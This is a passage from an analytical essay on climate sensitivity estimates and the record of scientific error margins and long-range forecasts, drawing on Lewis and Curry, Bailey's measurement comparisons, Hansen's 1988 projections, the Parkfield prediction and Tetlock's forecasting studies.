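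Curry's defenders could answer that a natural fluctuation might also change the clouds and let in more sunlight. It would then act much like a forcing, but to replace the known causes it would have to sustain about 1.8 W/m². The IPCC's 2021 report estimates that internal variability changed global temperature by −0.2 to +0.2°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, when total warming was about 1.1°C. Because that range extends below zero, variability may have hidden some of the human-caused warming instead of adding to it.

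### Low estimates from the measured warming

Curry's work with Nicholas Lewis makes a stronger case for low sensitivity, because it doesn't need an undiscovered cause. They compared 1869–1882 with 2007–2016, two periods with little volcanic activity. Their central figures were a warming of 0.80°C, a growth in forcing of 2.52 W/m² and a rise in the imbalance of 0.50 W/m². With 3.80 W/m² for a doubling of carbon dioxide, the calculation is:

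sensitivity = 3.80 × 0.80/(2.52 − 0.50) = 1.5°C

Using a temperature record that fills in regions without measurements raised the sensitivity estimate to 1.66°C, with a 95% upper bound of 2.7°C. Lewis (2018), in *Impact of recent forcing and ocean heat uptake data*, says that more than half of the 31 climate models examined had sensitivities above this bound when calculated in a comparable way. Allowing for feedbacks that change over time raised the estimate to 1.76°C and the upper bound to 3.1°C. A Norwegian group led by Skeie applied a different statistical method to the measured warming and ocean heat and obtained a median of 1.9°C.

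Lewis and Curry used the same formula as Sherwood and colleagues, so the disagreement comes from the inputs. Lewis and Curry would have found 2.3°C if they had replaced only their forcing with the group's 1.83 W/m², and 1.9°C if they had replaced only their warming with the group's 1.03°C. The forcing matters so much because nobody knows exactly how strongly aerosols have cooled the planet. Cowtan and Jacobs (2020), in *Comment on "the impact of recent forcing and ocean heat uptake data"*, mention earlier studies that identified known unknowns as reasons for the gap between such estimates and the models, namely uncertain forcing, the timing of the forcing and problems with the observations.

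The other main objection is that measured warming understates the long-term response because of the pattern effect. Lewis (2018) replied that natural fluctuations can't have contributed much to this effect if models simulate the climate's internal variability realistically. He also suggested that errors in the models or in the sea-temperature data might explain part of the effect.

This reply fits poorly with Curry's argument about natural variability. If models understate slow fluctuations in the ocean, those fluctuations could have produced the unusual warming pattern and held down the temperature. Lewis and Curry's estimate would then be too low. Lewis's 2022 estimate, which also drew on other evidence, was higher, at 2.2°C.

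### What a hidden cause has to explain

The main reply to the argument for hidden natural causes is that anyone who attributes most of the warming to one, such as a change in the sun, must also explain what cancelled the known effect of carbon dioxide. Laboratory measurements show which wavelengths of heat carbon dioxide absorbs, and instruments at two sites in the United States have recorded the effect outdoors. Between 2000 and 2010, rising carbon dioxide increased the heat radiation reaching the ground at those sites by about 0.2 W/m².

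The pattern of warming is also evidence about its cause. Extra carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere by radiating more heat to space, whereas a brighter sun would warm it along with the surface. Satellites show that the middle and upper stratosphere cooled by roughly 2°C between 1986 and 2022. Ozone loss contributed, but a brighter sun can't explain the cooling. RealClimate (2007) raised a similar objection to the idea that cosmic rays caused the warming by changing low cloud cover, noting that nights had warmed faster than days. Losing low clouds should mainly warm the days, when more sunlight gets through.

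Stratospheric cooling is weaker evidence against a hidden change in clouds, which could warm the surface without heating the stratosphere much. But the cooling does confirm that carbon dioxide is affecting the atmosphere as physicists expect, so any cloud effect would have to add to carbon dioxide's effect or counteract it near the surface. The rise in ocean heat limits the possibilities further, because the hidden cause must have increased the energy entering the planet, not just moved heat around.

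These observations are very strong evidence that greenhouse gases have caused most of the warming, but they constrain the exact sensitivity much less. As carbon dioxide rose, the stratosphere would cool and the ocean would warm whether the sensitivity was 1.7°C or 4°C. Both observations are also compatible with an iris, which would reduce the warming but leave carbon dioxide as its cause.

If sensitivity is very low, hidden causes must be larger to explain the observed warming, because a climate that resists warming from carbon dioxide generally also resists warming from the sun or from clouds. With Lewis and Curry's inputs, no hidden cause is needed at a sensitivity of 1.5°C, but at 0.64°C, the bottom of Lindzen's range, the planet would have needed about 5.2 W/m² of forcing to warm as much as it did. Lewis and Curry counted 2.52 W/m², so an iris that strong would require another undiscovered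 cause, larger than all the known forcing combined.

### The Energy Department's report

Several of these arguments reached American policy in July 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked Curry and four other scientists and economists (John Christy, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer) to review the evidence on greenhouse gases. The Department of Energy (2025) published their report as a draft for public comment.

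The group argued that climate models offer little guidance on climate sensitivity because their values range from 1.8 to 5.7°C, and that data-based methods give a lower and narrower range. They wrote that scientists might have underestimated the sun's contribution to late twentieth-century warming. According to the Department of Energy's summary (2025), they also concluded that warming seems less economically damaging than commonly believed, that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good, and that American policies would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate.

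The criticism of the models is weaker because the IPCC did not take its 2021 range for climate sensitivity from the spread of the models. The economic conclusions also depend on estimates of damage and the cost of cutting emissions, so low sensitivity alone is not enough to support them.

More than 85 scientists, led by the climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied in September 2025 with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the group of choosing data selectively, misrepresenting published studies and neglecting evidence against its conclusions, and judged the report unfit to guide policy. In a separate assessment that month, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had grown stronger since 2009 and was beyond scientific dispute.

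2009 mattered because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that year that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Federal limits on emissions depended on this "endangerment finding". The EPA proposed to repeal the finding when the Energy Department released the report, and used the draft to support the proposal.

Wright disbanded the group in September 2025, and a federal court later found that it had violated transparency laws. The EPA repealed the finding in February 2026 but said it was not relying on the report. States, cities and environmental groups sued. In a July 2026 motion, they objected that the agency had replaced the report with a new analysis whose methods and data it had not previously disclosed. The analysis supports the EPA's claim that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile. Menton (2026) quotes the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding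 Litigation*, which defends the repeal.

In mid-August the appeals court had still not set a timetable for arguments on the substance of the case, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), an article on Watts Up With That?, a website critical of mainstream climate science. The EPA then repealed more emissions rules. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* noted that the courts had yet to decide whether the agency could abandon climate regulation altogether.

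### The premise both sides share

Kopp and Curry disagree about the Energy Department's report, but both have argued that climate models are incomplete and that scientists should admit more uncertainty. Kopp and his colleagues used this argument to warn of unexpectedly severe changes, whereas Curry uses it to question forecasts of high warming.

Without further evidence, incomplete knowledge can't show whether the warming forecasts are too high or too low. A hidden cause that added 0.5 W/m² to the past forcing would lower the estimated sensitivity from 3.3 to 2.4°C. A hidden cooling influence of the same size would raise the estimate to 5.6°C, because greenhouse gases would have produced the measured warming despite more cooling. The rise is larger than the fall because of the division in the formula, but that isn't evidence that either hidden influence exists.

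## How often do careful scientific error estimates fail?

The right width for a climate forecast's range depends partly on how often careful scientists understate their margins of error. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments includes a failure rate of this kind, and the IPCC assumed a low one when it judged that its lines of evidence were unlikely to all share a bias. Nobody can yet check the margin on climate sensitivity, but scientists in other fields have tested thousands of margins by measuring the same quantities again.

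*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), the largest of these tests, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The measurements came from medical trials, nuclear physics, particle physics and exercises in which several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing each other's results. Each quantity had at least five measurements with stated margins of error.

Bailey took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined margin of error:

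z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measurements, and the margins u₁ and u₂ are their standard errors, meaning that the true value should fall within that margin of the measurement about 68% of the time. If one team reports 80 ± 3 and another reports 100 ± 4, the combined margin is √(9 + 16) = 5, and z = 20/5 = 4. If the margins are right and errors follow a bell curve, z should exceed 5 in about 6 pairs in 10 million.

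| Field | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | z that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |

The failure rate therefore depends on how large a disagreement one counts as a failure. In medicine, disagreements beyond two standard errors are about four times as common as they should be, and those beyond five are about 35,000 times as common. Scientists judge the size of their ordinary errors fairly well, but they greatly underestimate the chance of a very large one.

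Error estimates don't seem to be more reliable for important quantities. In a separate set of seven physical constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, 7.8% of pairs of measurements disagreed by more than five standard errors. Newer measurements were mostly no better than older ones.

A large z means that at least one of the two measurements is badly wrong, but it doesn't show which. Comparing measurements can also miss errors, because two measurements with the same fault will agree. Outside the laboratory comparisons, researchers usually had some idea of what answer to expect, and Bailey thinks this probably hid some disagreements in physics.

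### Why large errors are so common

The Student-t distribution fits Bailey's data much better than a bell curve does. Its height at a value x is proportional to:

[1 + (1/ν)((x − μ)/σ)²]^(−(ν + 1)/2)

In this formula, μ is the centre, σ sets the width, and ν, the number of degrees of freedom, sets how fat the tails are. A very large ν gives a bell curve. In Bailey's four fields, ν is between 1.6 and 3.3. With ν = 3, the curve's height falls by a factor of about 11 between three and six widths from the centre, compared with about 700,000 for a bell curve.

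The fat tails come from uncertainty about the bell curve's width. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a paper on statistical methods in physics, explains that a Student-t arises when someone estimates that width from the spread of ν + 1 observations. Four observations can lie close together by luck, which makes the estimated width too small and an ordinary error look enormous by comparison.

Most of the teams in Bailey's data had far more than four observations, so he looks for the cause in how researchers check their work. They change the instruments, the place or the assumptions, and investigate further if the result changes. These checks will usually reveal a large hidden error, but they can miss it if few of them are independent. In Bailey's model, ν is about N − 1 + α, where N is the number of independent checks and α describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. With α = 1, three independent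 checks give ν = 3.

Bailey rejects simpler explanations. If scientists understated every margin by the same factor, the result would be a wider bell curve without fat tails. Journals' preference for striking results can't explain the tails either, because journals would have to reject millions of studies for every false result they publish that is five standard errors out.

One of Bailey's examples of an unknown unknown comes from LEP, the Large Electron–Positron collider near Geneva. Physicists used it to measure the mass of the Z boson, which required knowing the accelerator's magnetic field precisely. For the first five years, nobody considered that local trains might affect the field. Better monitoring then revealed unexpected variations, and after a long investigation the physicists traced them to current that leaked from an electric railway into the ground and flowed through the collider's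 vacuum pipe. They were able to find this source of error without having listed it beforehand because they were measuring the field itself.

### When different methods agree on a wrong answer

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) examines how accurate past estimates of physical constants turned out to be. One example is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by three standard deviations because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

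In *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) use a "surprise index", the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old value. It should be 2%, but they put it at about 10 to 40% for physical measurements. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson gives a lower figure of 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties.

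The speed of light shows how a combined estimate can fail. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, recounts that a very careful experiment with rotating mirrors gave 299,774 kilometres per second in 1935, with a margin of 6. Two other physicists used a different method and both got 299,771. In 1942 Raymond Birge reviewed all the evidence and recommended 299,776, with a margin of 4. From 1947 new measurements were about 17 kilometres per second above Birge's value, or four of his standard deviations, and the modern value is 299,792.

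Looking back on this in 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four completely different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their margins implied they should. He concluded that an investigator with a new apparatus looks for faults until the result is close to the accepted value, then stops. Some of the first signs of the error came from outside the laboratories. During the Second World War, engineers running a British radar system for guiding bombers found that their distances were systematically off, and that using a higher speed of light largely corrected them.

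### Ranges that people give from judgement

Climate assessments also rely on judgement, and psychologists have tested how well people judge their own uncertainty. They ask people for a range they are 98% sure contains some number, then check whether it does. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that 20 to 45% of the true values typically fall outside these ranges, instead of the expected 2%. This happens with experts in the subject as well as lay people. More recently, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside ranges that experts had given a 75% chance of containing them.

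National security officials do no better. Friedman's 2025 study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 officials from over 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. Two minutes of reading about this bias improved the scores of a randomly chosen group, but their average score was still worse than if they had always answered 50%.

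The officials were answering quick survey questions, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Climate scientists spend years on an assessment and argue over it with colleagues, so Friedman's 57% is weak evidence of how often their ranges fail. Some experts are also well calibrated, such as weather forecasters, whose probabilities of rain match how often it rains. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute this to practice on many similar events with rapid feedback. Someone forecasting the climate of 2100 doesn't have many similar events to practise on or rapid feedback.

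### Population and energy forecasts

In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter looked for the same pattern in forecasts. He compared the United Nations' 1972 projections of national populations in 1985 with the actual populations. He did the same for official American projections of energy use in 1990, made three to seven years ahead. Each projection had a low, a middle and a high value, and he assumed that the low and high values marked a 68% range.

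He then estimated how much wider the true range of errors was. On a bell curve, about 5% of outcomes miss by more than two standard deviations. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that the share is about 25% for the distribution that fits physical measurements and almost half for the one that fits the population and energy forecasts. The energy forecasts made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those from 1983, but the forecasters had narrowed their ranges, so large misses were about as common as before.

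Shlyakhter and Kammen, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, proposed widening the error ranges of new forecasts based on how often past forecasts had failed. For example, the United Nations had projected that France would have 58.0 to 59.7 million people in 2005. Treating this as a 95% range and multiplying its width by about four gave 55.2 to 62.1 million. The actual population was about 61 million, which the wider range included and the UN's range did not.

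The failure rate is hard to interpret for two reasons. The forecasters never said what probability their ranges had, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from Shlyakhter's assumption that it was 68%. But he also left out the worst misses, including 31 of the 164 countries, some of which had unexpected movements of refugees. A forecaster worried about surprises would want those cases included.

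Population and energy use also depend on what people decide to do, which makes them more like future emissions than climate sensitivity. The record of physical measurements is a closer comparison for climate sensitivity.

### Widening an estimate of climate sensitivity

Suppose a forecaster puts climate sensitivity at 3°C with a standard deviation of 0.7°C. A sensitivity of 6°C is then 3/0.7, or about 4.3, standard deviations above the centre. Replacing the bell curve with a Student-t of the same centre and σ changes the chance of exceeding 6°C as follows:

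| Distribution | Chance of more than 6°C |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 in 110,000 |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 1 in 86 |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 1 in 40 |

With ν = 3, which is typical of the fields Bailey studied, the chance rises about 1,300-fold, to 1.2%. Part of the increase occurs because a Student-t with the same σ also has a wider 68% range. If the forecaster keeps the 68% range at 2.3 to 3.7°C and fattens only the tails, the chance is 0.7%.

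But the Student-t distribution is symmetrical, so it also gives a 1.2% chance that the climate sensitivity is below zero, meaning that carbon dioxide cools the planet, which is physically impossible. Shlyakhter saw the problem and suggested cutting off absurd values, but he had no general rule for doing so when the outside evidence is uncertain.

The 1,300-fold increase is also misleading because a bell curve in degrees is a poor starting point. Sensitivity is calculated by dividing by the net feedback λ, so it makes more sense to put the distribution on λ. Sherwood and colleagues' 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C corresponds to a λ between about −1.54 and −1.03. A bell curve fitted to those λ values gives a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.8°C, almost the same as the group's own 90% range, and already puts the chance of more than 6°C at about 1%. A Student-t with ν = 3 raises this chance to about 5%, or between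 4 and 5% after removing positive values of λ.

If assessments of climate sensitivity fail as often as ordinary measurements do, a sensitivity above 6°C is around four times as likely as the 2020 range implies. That would matter a lot for worst-case planning, though it would barely change the central estimate.

### Does the record apply to an assessed range?

An assessed range might deserve more trust than a single measurement, because its authors compare several lines of evidence and look for ways each could mislead. Careful comparison does seem to help. When six leading national laboratories compared their standards for quantities such as length and mass, Bailey found much lighter tails (ν of about 10). But the same laboratories' chemical measurements, such as the mercury in salmon, had a ν of about 2. In Bailey's model, a ν of 10 would require around ten independent checks, but climate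 scientists have three main lines of evidence.

The IPCC had also widened the range for each line of evidence before combining them, so widening the result again could count the same doubt twice. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, discusses this problem. People's 50% ranges typically contain the truth only a third of the time, but someone who knows this may have already widened their range. The post suggests writing down a naive range first, then multiplying its width by 1.5. Climate assessors can't easily do this because they no longer have a naive range.

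Birge's recommended speed of light was also an assessed range, which is a reason not to give such ranges special trust. He combined results from different methods, and their errors still pointed the same way. In *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, Grégis (2018) describes a dilemma between safety and precision in recommending such constants, and climate assessors face the same dilemma.

Combining evidence can even make error estimates less reliable. In 1995 two researchers published estimates of climate sensitivity from interviews with 16 climate experts, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter later combined them using a form of Bayes' rule. One expert was sure that the sensitivity was no more than 1°C. Including that answer gave a combined range of 0.7–1.0°C, the only values that no expert had excluded. Without that expert, the 98% range was 1.6–2.8°C, which doesn't contain today's best estimate of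 3°C. This range was narrower than most of the experts' own ranges, even though Hammitt and Shlyakhter assumed that the experts' errors were strongly related.

Those experts had all read much the same literature, whereas ice-age sediments and satellite measurements have less in common, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer assessments. But like Birge's evidence, Sherwood and colleagues' four separate estimates are rather close together given their wide margins. They all lie between 2.5 and 3.8°C, though with only four numbers this could easily be luck.

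Researchers could largely settle how often error estimates fail in climate science by collecting past assessed ranges for quantities that scientists have since measured far more precisely, and counting how often the later value fell outside the range. If errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, about 6% of them should exceed three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a bell curve. Fifty independent cases without such a miss would be strong evidence against tails that fat, because a distribution with those tails would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

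It is hard to find 50 cases for testing climate error estimates. When Shlyakhter tested physical measurements, he required the new margin of error to be at least four times smaller than the old one. The range for the cloud feedback falls short of that because it has only halved since 2013. Many climate estimates also depend on the same models, so they are not independent tests. Checks of past warming forecasts provide a few more cases.

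Researchers could test sooner for Birge's problem, the tendency to stop looking for errors once a result matches the expected value. In some precision experiments, physicists hide the result from themselves until they have settled on their methods, a practice called blind analysis. If several teams estimated climate sensitivity this way and their estimates varied more than the published ones, some of the present agreement around 3°C would be due to researchers no longer looking for errors once they reached that value.

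## How well have long-range forecasts done when they could be checked?

Climate modellers have published forecasts of global temperature since 1970, and many have now run for decades. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 of these forecasts with what happened. Fourteen came from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and the other three were the main projections in the IPCC's first three reports. The team scored only the years after publication, up to 2017 at the latest, so no modeller could have known the outcome.

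A projection passed if its warming rate matched the observed rate within a 95% margin of error. Ten of the 17 projections passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because its modellers guessed future emissions wrongly. Some assumed that carbon dioxide would reach 450 ppm by 2020, as RealClimate notes, when the actual level was about 414. To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given forcing:

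implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

The 3.7 W/m² is their figure for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, so the result is roughly the warming a model would show by the time carbon dioxide had gradually doubled. Of the 17, 14 passed this test.

They also gave each projection a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection)/(error of a forecast of no change)

If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model projected 0.25°C, the projection's skill score is 0.75. The average score for temperature was 0.69 both before and after correcting for forcing, so the correction didn't make the projections more accurate on average. More projections agreed with observations within the margin of error after the correction, probably in part because uncertainty about the actual forcing widened that margin.

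Predicting no change was a serious alternative in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. By the 1990s, a forecaster could have done better than predicting no change by extending the recent trend. The 17 projections are also not all independent tests, since five came from papers led by the NASA scientist James Hansen.

Several of the 1970s models got the temperature right because two omissions cancelled out. They left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly to forcing. They also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, which made the total forcing too weak. Checking only their temperatures would not have revealed either omission.

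### Hansen's 1988 projection

The projection that Hansen made famous in testimony to the US Senate in June 1988 had three scenarios: A with high emissions, C with drastic cuts, and B in between. Hansen and colleagues thought B was "perhaps the most plausible of the three". The table combines the skill scores up to 2017 with the trends in RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026.

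| Scenario | Growth in forcing compared with reality | Skill on temperature | Skill after correcting for forcing | Warming per decade since 1984 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| B | 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| C | Roughly no growth after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Observed | – | – | – | 0.23 |

Scenario B projected about 54% more warming between 1988 and 2017 than occurred. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, mainly because Hansen's group overestimated future methane and halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. The model therefore warmed about 21% too much for its forcing (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). That is within the margin of error, so Scenario B passes the second test.

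The model had a climate sensitivity of 4.2°C. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here*, written by climate scientists for the testimony's thirtieth anniversary, estimated that about 3.6°C would have fitted better. Two known unknowns, how much people would emit and how strong the feedbacks were, are therefore enough to explain the miss without an undiscovered effect.

Scenario C had the best temperature score of the three scenarios but the worst after the correction. However, the correction works badly when forcing stops growing, because the planet keeps warming in response to earlier emissions.

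### Newer models

Hausfather extended the comparison to October 2025 in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. On average, models from about 2004 match the warming since 1970 almost exactly. Those from about 2011 warm around 10% too fast, and those from about 2020 warm around 23% too fast because some of the newest models have very high climate sensitivities.

Most of that warming had already happened when modellers ran these models, so it is a weak test of their forecasts. Since then, the older models have been too cool. The observed warming trend over the past 18 years is faster than in 95% of runs of the 2011 models. The surface has recently warmed by about 0.4°C per decade, but Hausfather suspects that natural fluctuations caused part of this and puts the human-caused rate at around 0.27°C per decade.

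Short periods can be a misleading test of climate models. Between 1998 and 2012, warming seemed to lag behind the models, and scientists debated whether they had missed something. Much of the gap later disappeared. Natural fluctuations had slowed the warming, and a switch from ships to buoys had biased the sea temperature measurements.

Removing the newest models whose short-term response lies outside the IPCC's likely range restores the match with warming since 1970. But the IPCC based that range partly on measured warming, so the selection itself explains part of the improvement.

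A good record for the global average also doesn't guarantee a good record for other quantities. Spencer's *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* compares 39 models with measurements of the air above the tropics, and all 39 show faster warming than was measured. RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons* includes two critiques of how Spencer makes such comparisons.

### The range that lasted four decades

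In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5°C. According to RealClimate's *Climate sensitivity* (2006), Charney took the sensitivities of two models, 2°C and 4°C, and widened the range by half a degree at each end.

The panel also looked for unknown unknowns and concluded that it could find no overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible or reverse it (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago*, 2019). Nobody has found one since, which is a real success. But the panel was ruling out an error of almost 3°C, and a much smaller missing effect could still matter a great deal.

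By 2001 the IPCC's models had climate sensitivities from 2 to 5.1°C. The IPCC nevertheless kept the 1979 range, which didn't extend to 5.1°C, and wrote that it "encompasses the estimates from the current models in active use" (*Using the past to constrain the future*, 2012). It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and put it back to 1.5°C in 2013 (*The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, 2020). The likely range narrowed to 2.5–4°C only in 2021.

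One way to judge the 1979 range is to treat the two models as independent, unbiased measurements of the sensitivity. Their average is 3°C, and a Student-t distribution with ν = 1, which suits a sample of two, gives a 66% range of 1.3 to 4.7°C, close to Charney's. But the 90% range is −3.3 to 9.3°C, so the two models alone gave almost no information about extreme values. The panel could also rely on basic physics, but most of the evidence from ice cores and ocean sediments that now limits high sensitivities came later.

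Scientists were therefore learning while the range stayed the same, because they were gathering the evidence to justify it. They were also slow to narrow it. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’* points to the difficulty of modelling feedbacks, especially from clouds, and *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls the lack of progress from observations a "stalemate". More models could not have solved this because, as *Young People's Burden* (2016) argues, unknown unknowns would keep any estimate from models alone uncertain.

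The IPCC's decision in 2001 looks more like the habit Birge noticed in measurements of the speed of light, where investigators stayed close to the accepted value. Charney's range has agreed with later estimates, and today's best estimate of 3°C is in the middle of it. But nobody has yet measured climate sensitivity directly, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful test would be.

### The Parkfield earthquake

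Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, fitted a straight line to the dates:

date = 21.7 × (number of the earthquake) + 1836.2

The line puts the seventh earthquake in early 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years either side. The forecast was therefore that the earthquake should come before 1993. This was the first earthquake prediction the national evaluation council approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*.

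The predicted earthquake came in September 2004, later than the central date by more than three times the stated margin. Bakun and Lindh had left the 1934 earthquake out of the fit because it came a decade too early to fit the line. Their model allowed for early earthquakes like that one, which they explained as a rupture triggered by a smaller shock, but it did not allow for late ones.

Leaving out the 1934 earthquake made the record look much more regular than it was. The five intervals between the earthquakes were about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, which average 22 with a standard deviation of 7. If the next interval comes from the same bell curve as these five, the 95% range for the date of the next earthquake extends to about 2010 and includes the actual date. The forecasters could have made this calculation in 1985 without knowing anything more about faults.

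Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that an earthquake like the one in 2004 was reasonably likely to happen by chance. They also criticise later versions of the theory behind the 1985 prediction because their extra adjustable parameters make them harder to refute.

The failure of the Parkfield forecast is weak evidence about climate physics, because that forecast extended a pattern in the dates of six earthquakes, whereas a warming forecast is based on a measured energy budget. The failure is more useful as a warning about margins of error. Bakun and Lindh calculated their margin on the assumption that their model was right, and a late earthquake was a surprise only because the model excluded it.

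### Forecasts of politics and technology

Psychologists have rarely tested forecasts over decades, and old forecasts are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception. Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes in national borders through secession, war or negotiation. Some forecasters were specialists in the subject, and the rest were well-educated people from other fields.

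The team scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They compared these scores with those of a rule that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change later occurred. The rule is hard to beat because it uses a share that nobody could have known beforehand.

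| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Others | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to the changes that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than the other forecasters, and over 25 years both groups only slightly beat the simple rule.

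Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the principles behind building a bomb are much better defined than those behind a change of borders. If so, long-range forecasts should do best where stable principles govern the outcome. The climate's response to carbon dioxide should then be easier to forecast than emissions, which fits the errors in Hansen's Scenario B.

The study is small, though, and only three countries changed their nuclear status. Participants spent about a minute on each judgement. The team deliberately chose things that change slowly, and in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to critics, they accept that most of the questions may have been easy. Participants also had to answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the results can't show whether anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

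Another problem with judging forecasters by their record is that those who underestimate a rare disaster will have the better record until it happens. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

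A newer tournament includes questions related to climate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 questions, out of 172, that it could score by 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology:

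| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended existing trends. Their accuracy also had almost no relation to how large they thought the long-term risks to humanity were, so these scores can't settle the disagreement between Ord and Halstead. The question about global temperature can't be scored until 2030.

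### Tests before the due date

Scientists can test climate models before 2100, but some of the tests are much weaker than they look. Modellers adjust uncertain parameters until a model behaves realistically, a process called tuning. If they tuned a model to match past warming, or chose it because it matched, the match is poor evidence that the model is right.

Models with different climate sensitivities can match the same past warming if they also differ in aerosol forcing. Since the nineteenth century, the planet has warmed by 1.03°C and its energy imbalance has grown by 0.6 W/m². If all forcings except aerosols add up to 2.9 W/m², a model with a sensitivity of 2.5°C matches the warming with an aerosol forcing of −0.65 W/m², and one with a sensitivity of 4.5°C matches it with −1.4 W/m². Both aerosol values are within the IPCC's range. The two models' forecasts will diverge as carbon dioxide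 rises and the air gets cleaner.

By Bayes' rule, matching the past is weak evidence for a model that modellers tuned to match it. Suppose two models are equally likely to be right, and tuning gave each a 95% chance of matching the past. After both match it, they are still equally likely to be right. Suppose they then make forecasts, and the right model has a 90% chance of passing while the wrong one has a 30% chance. If a model passes, the probability that it is the right one rises from 50% to 75%.

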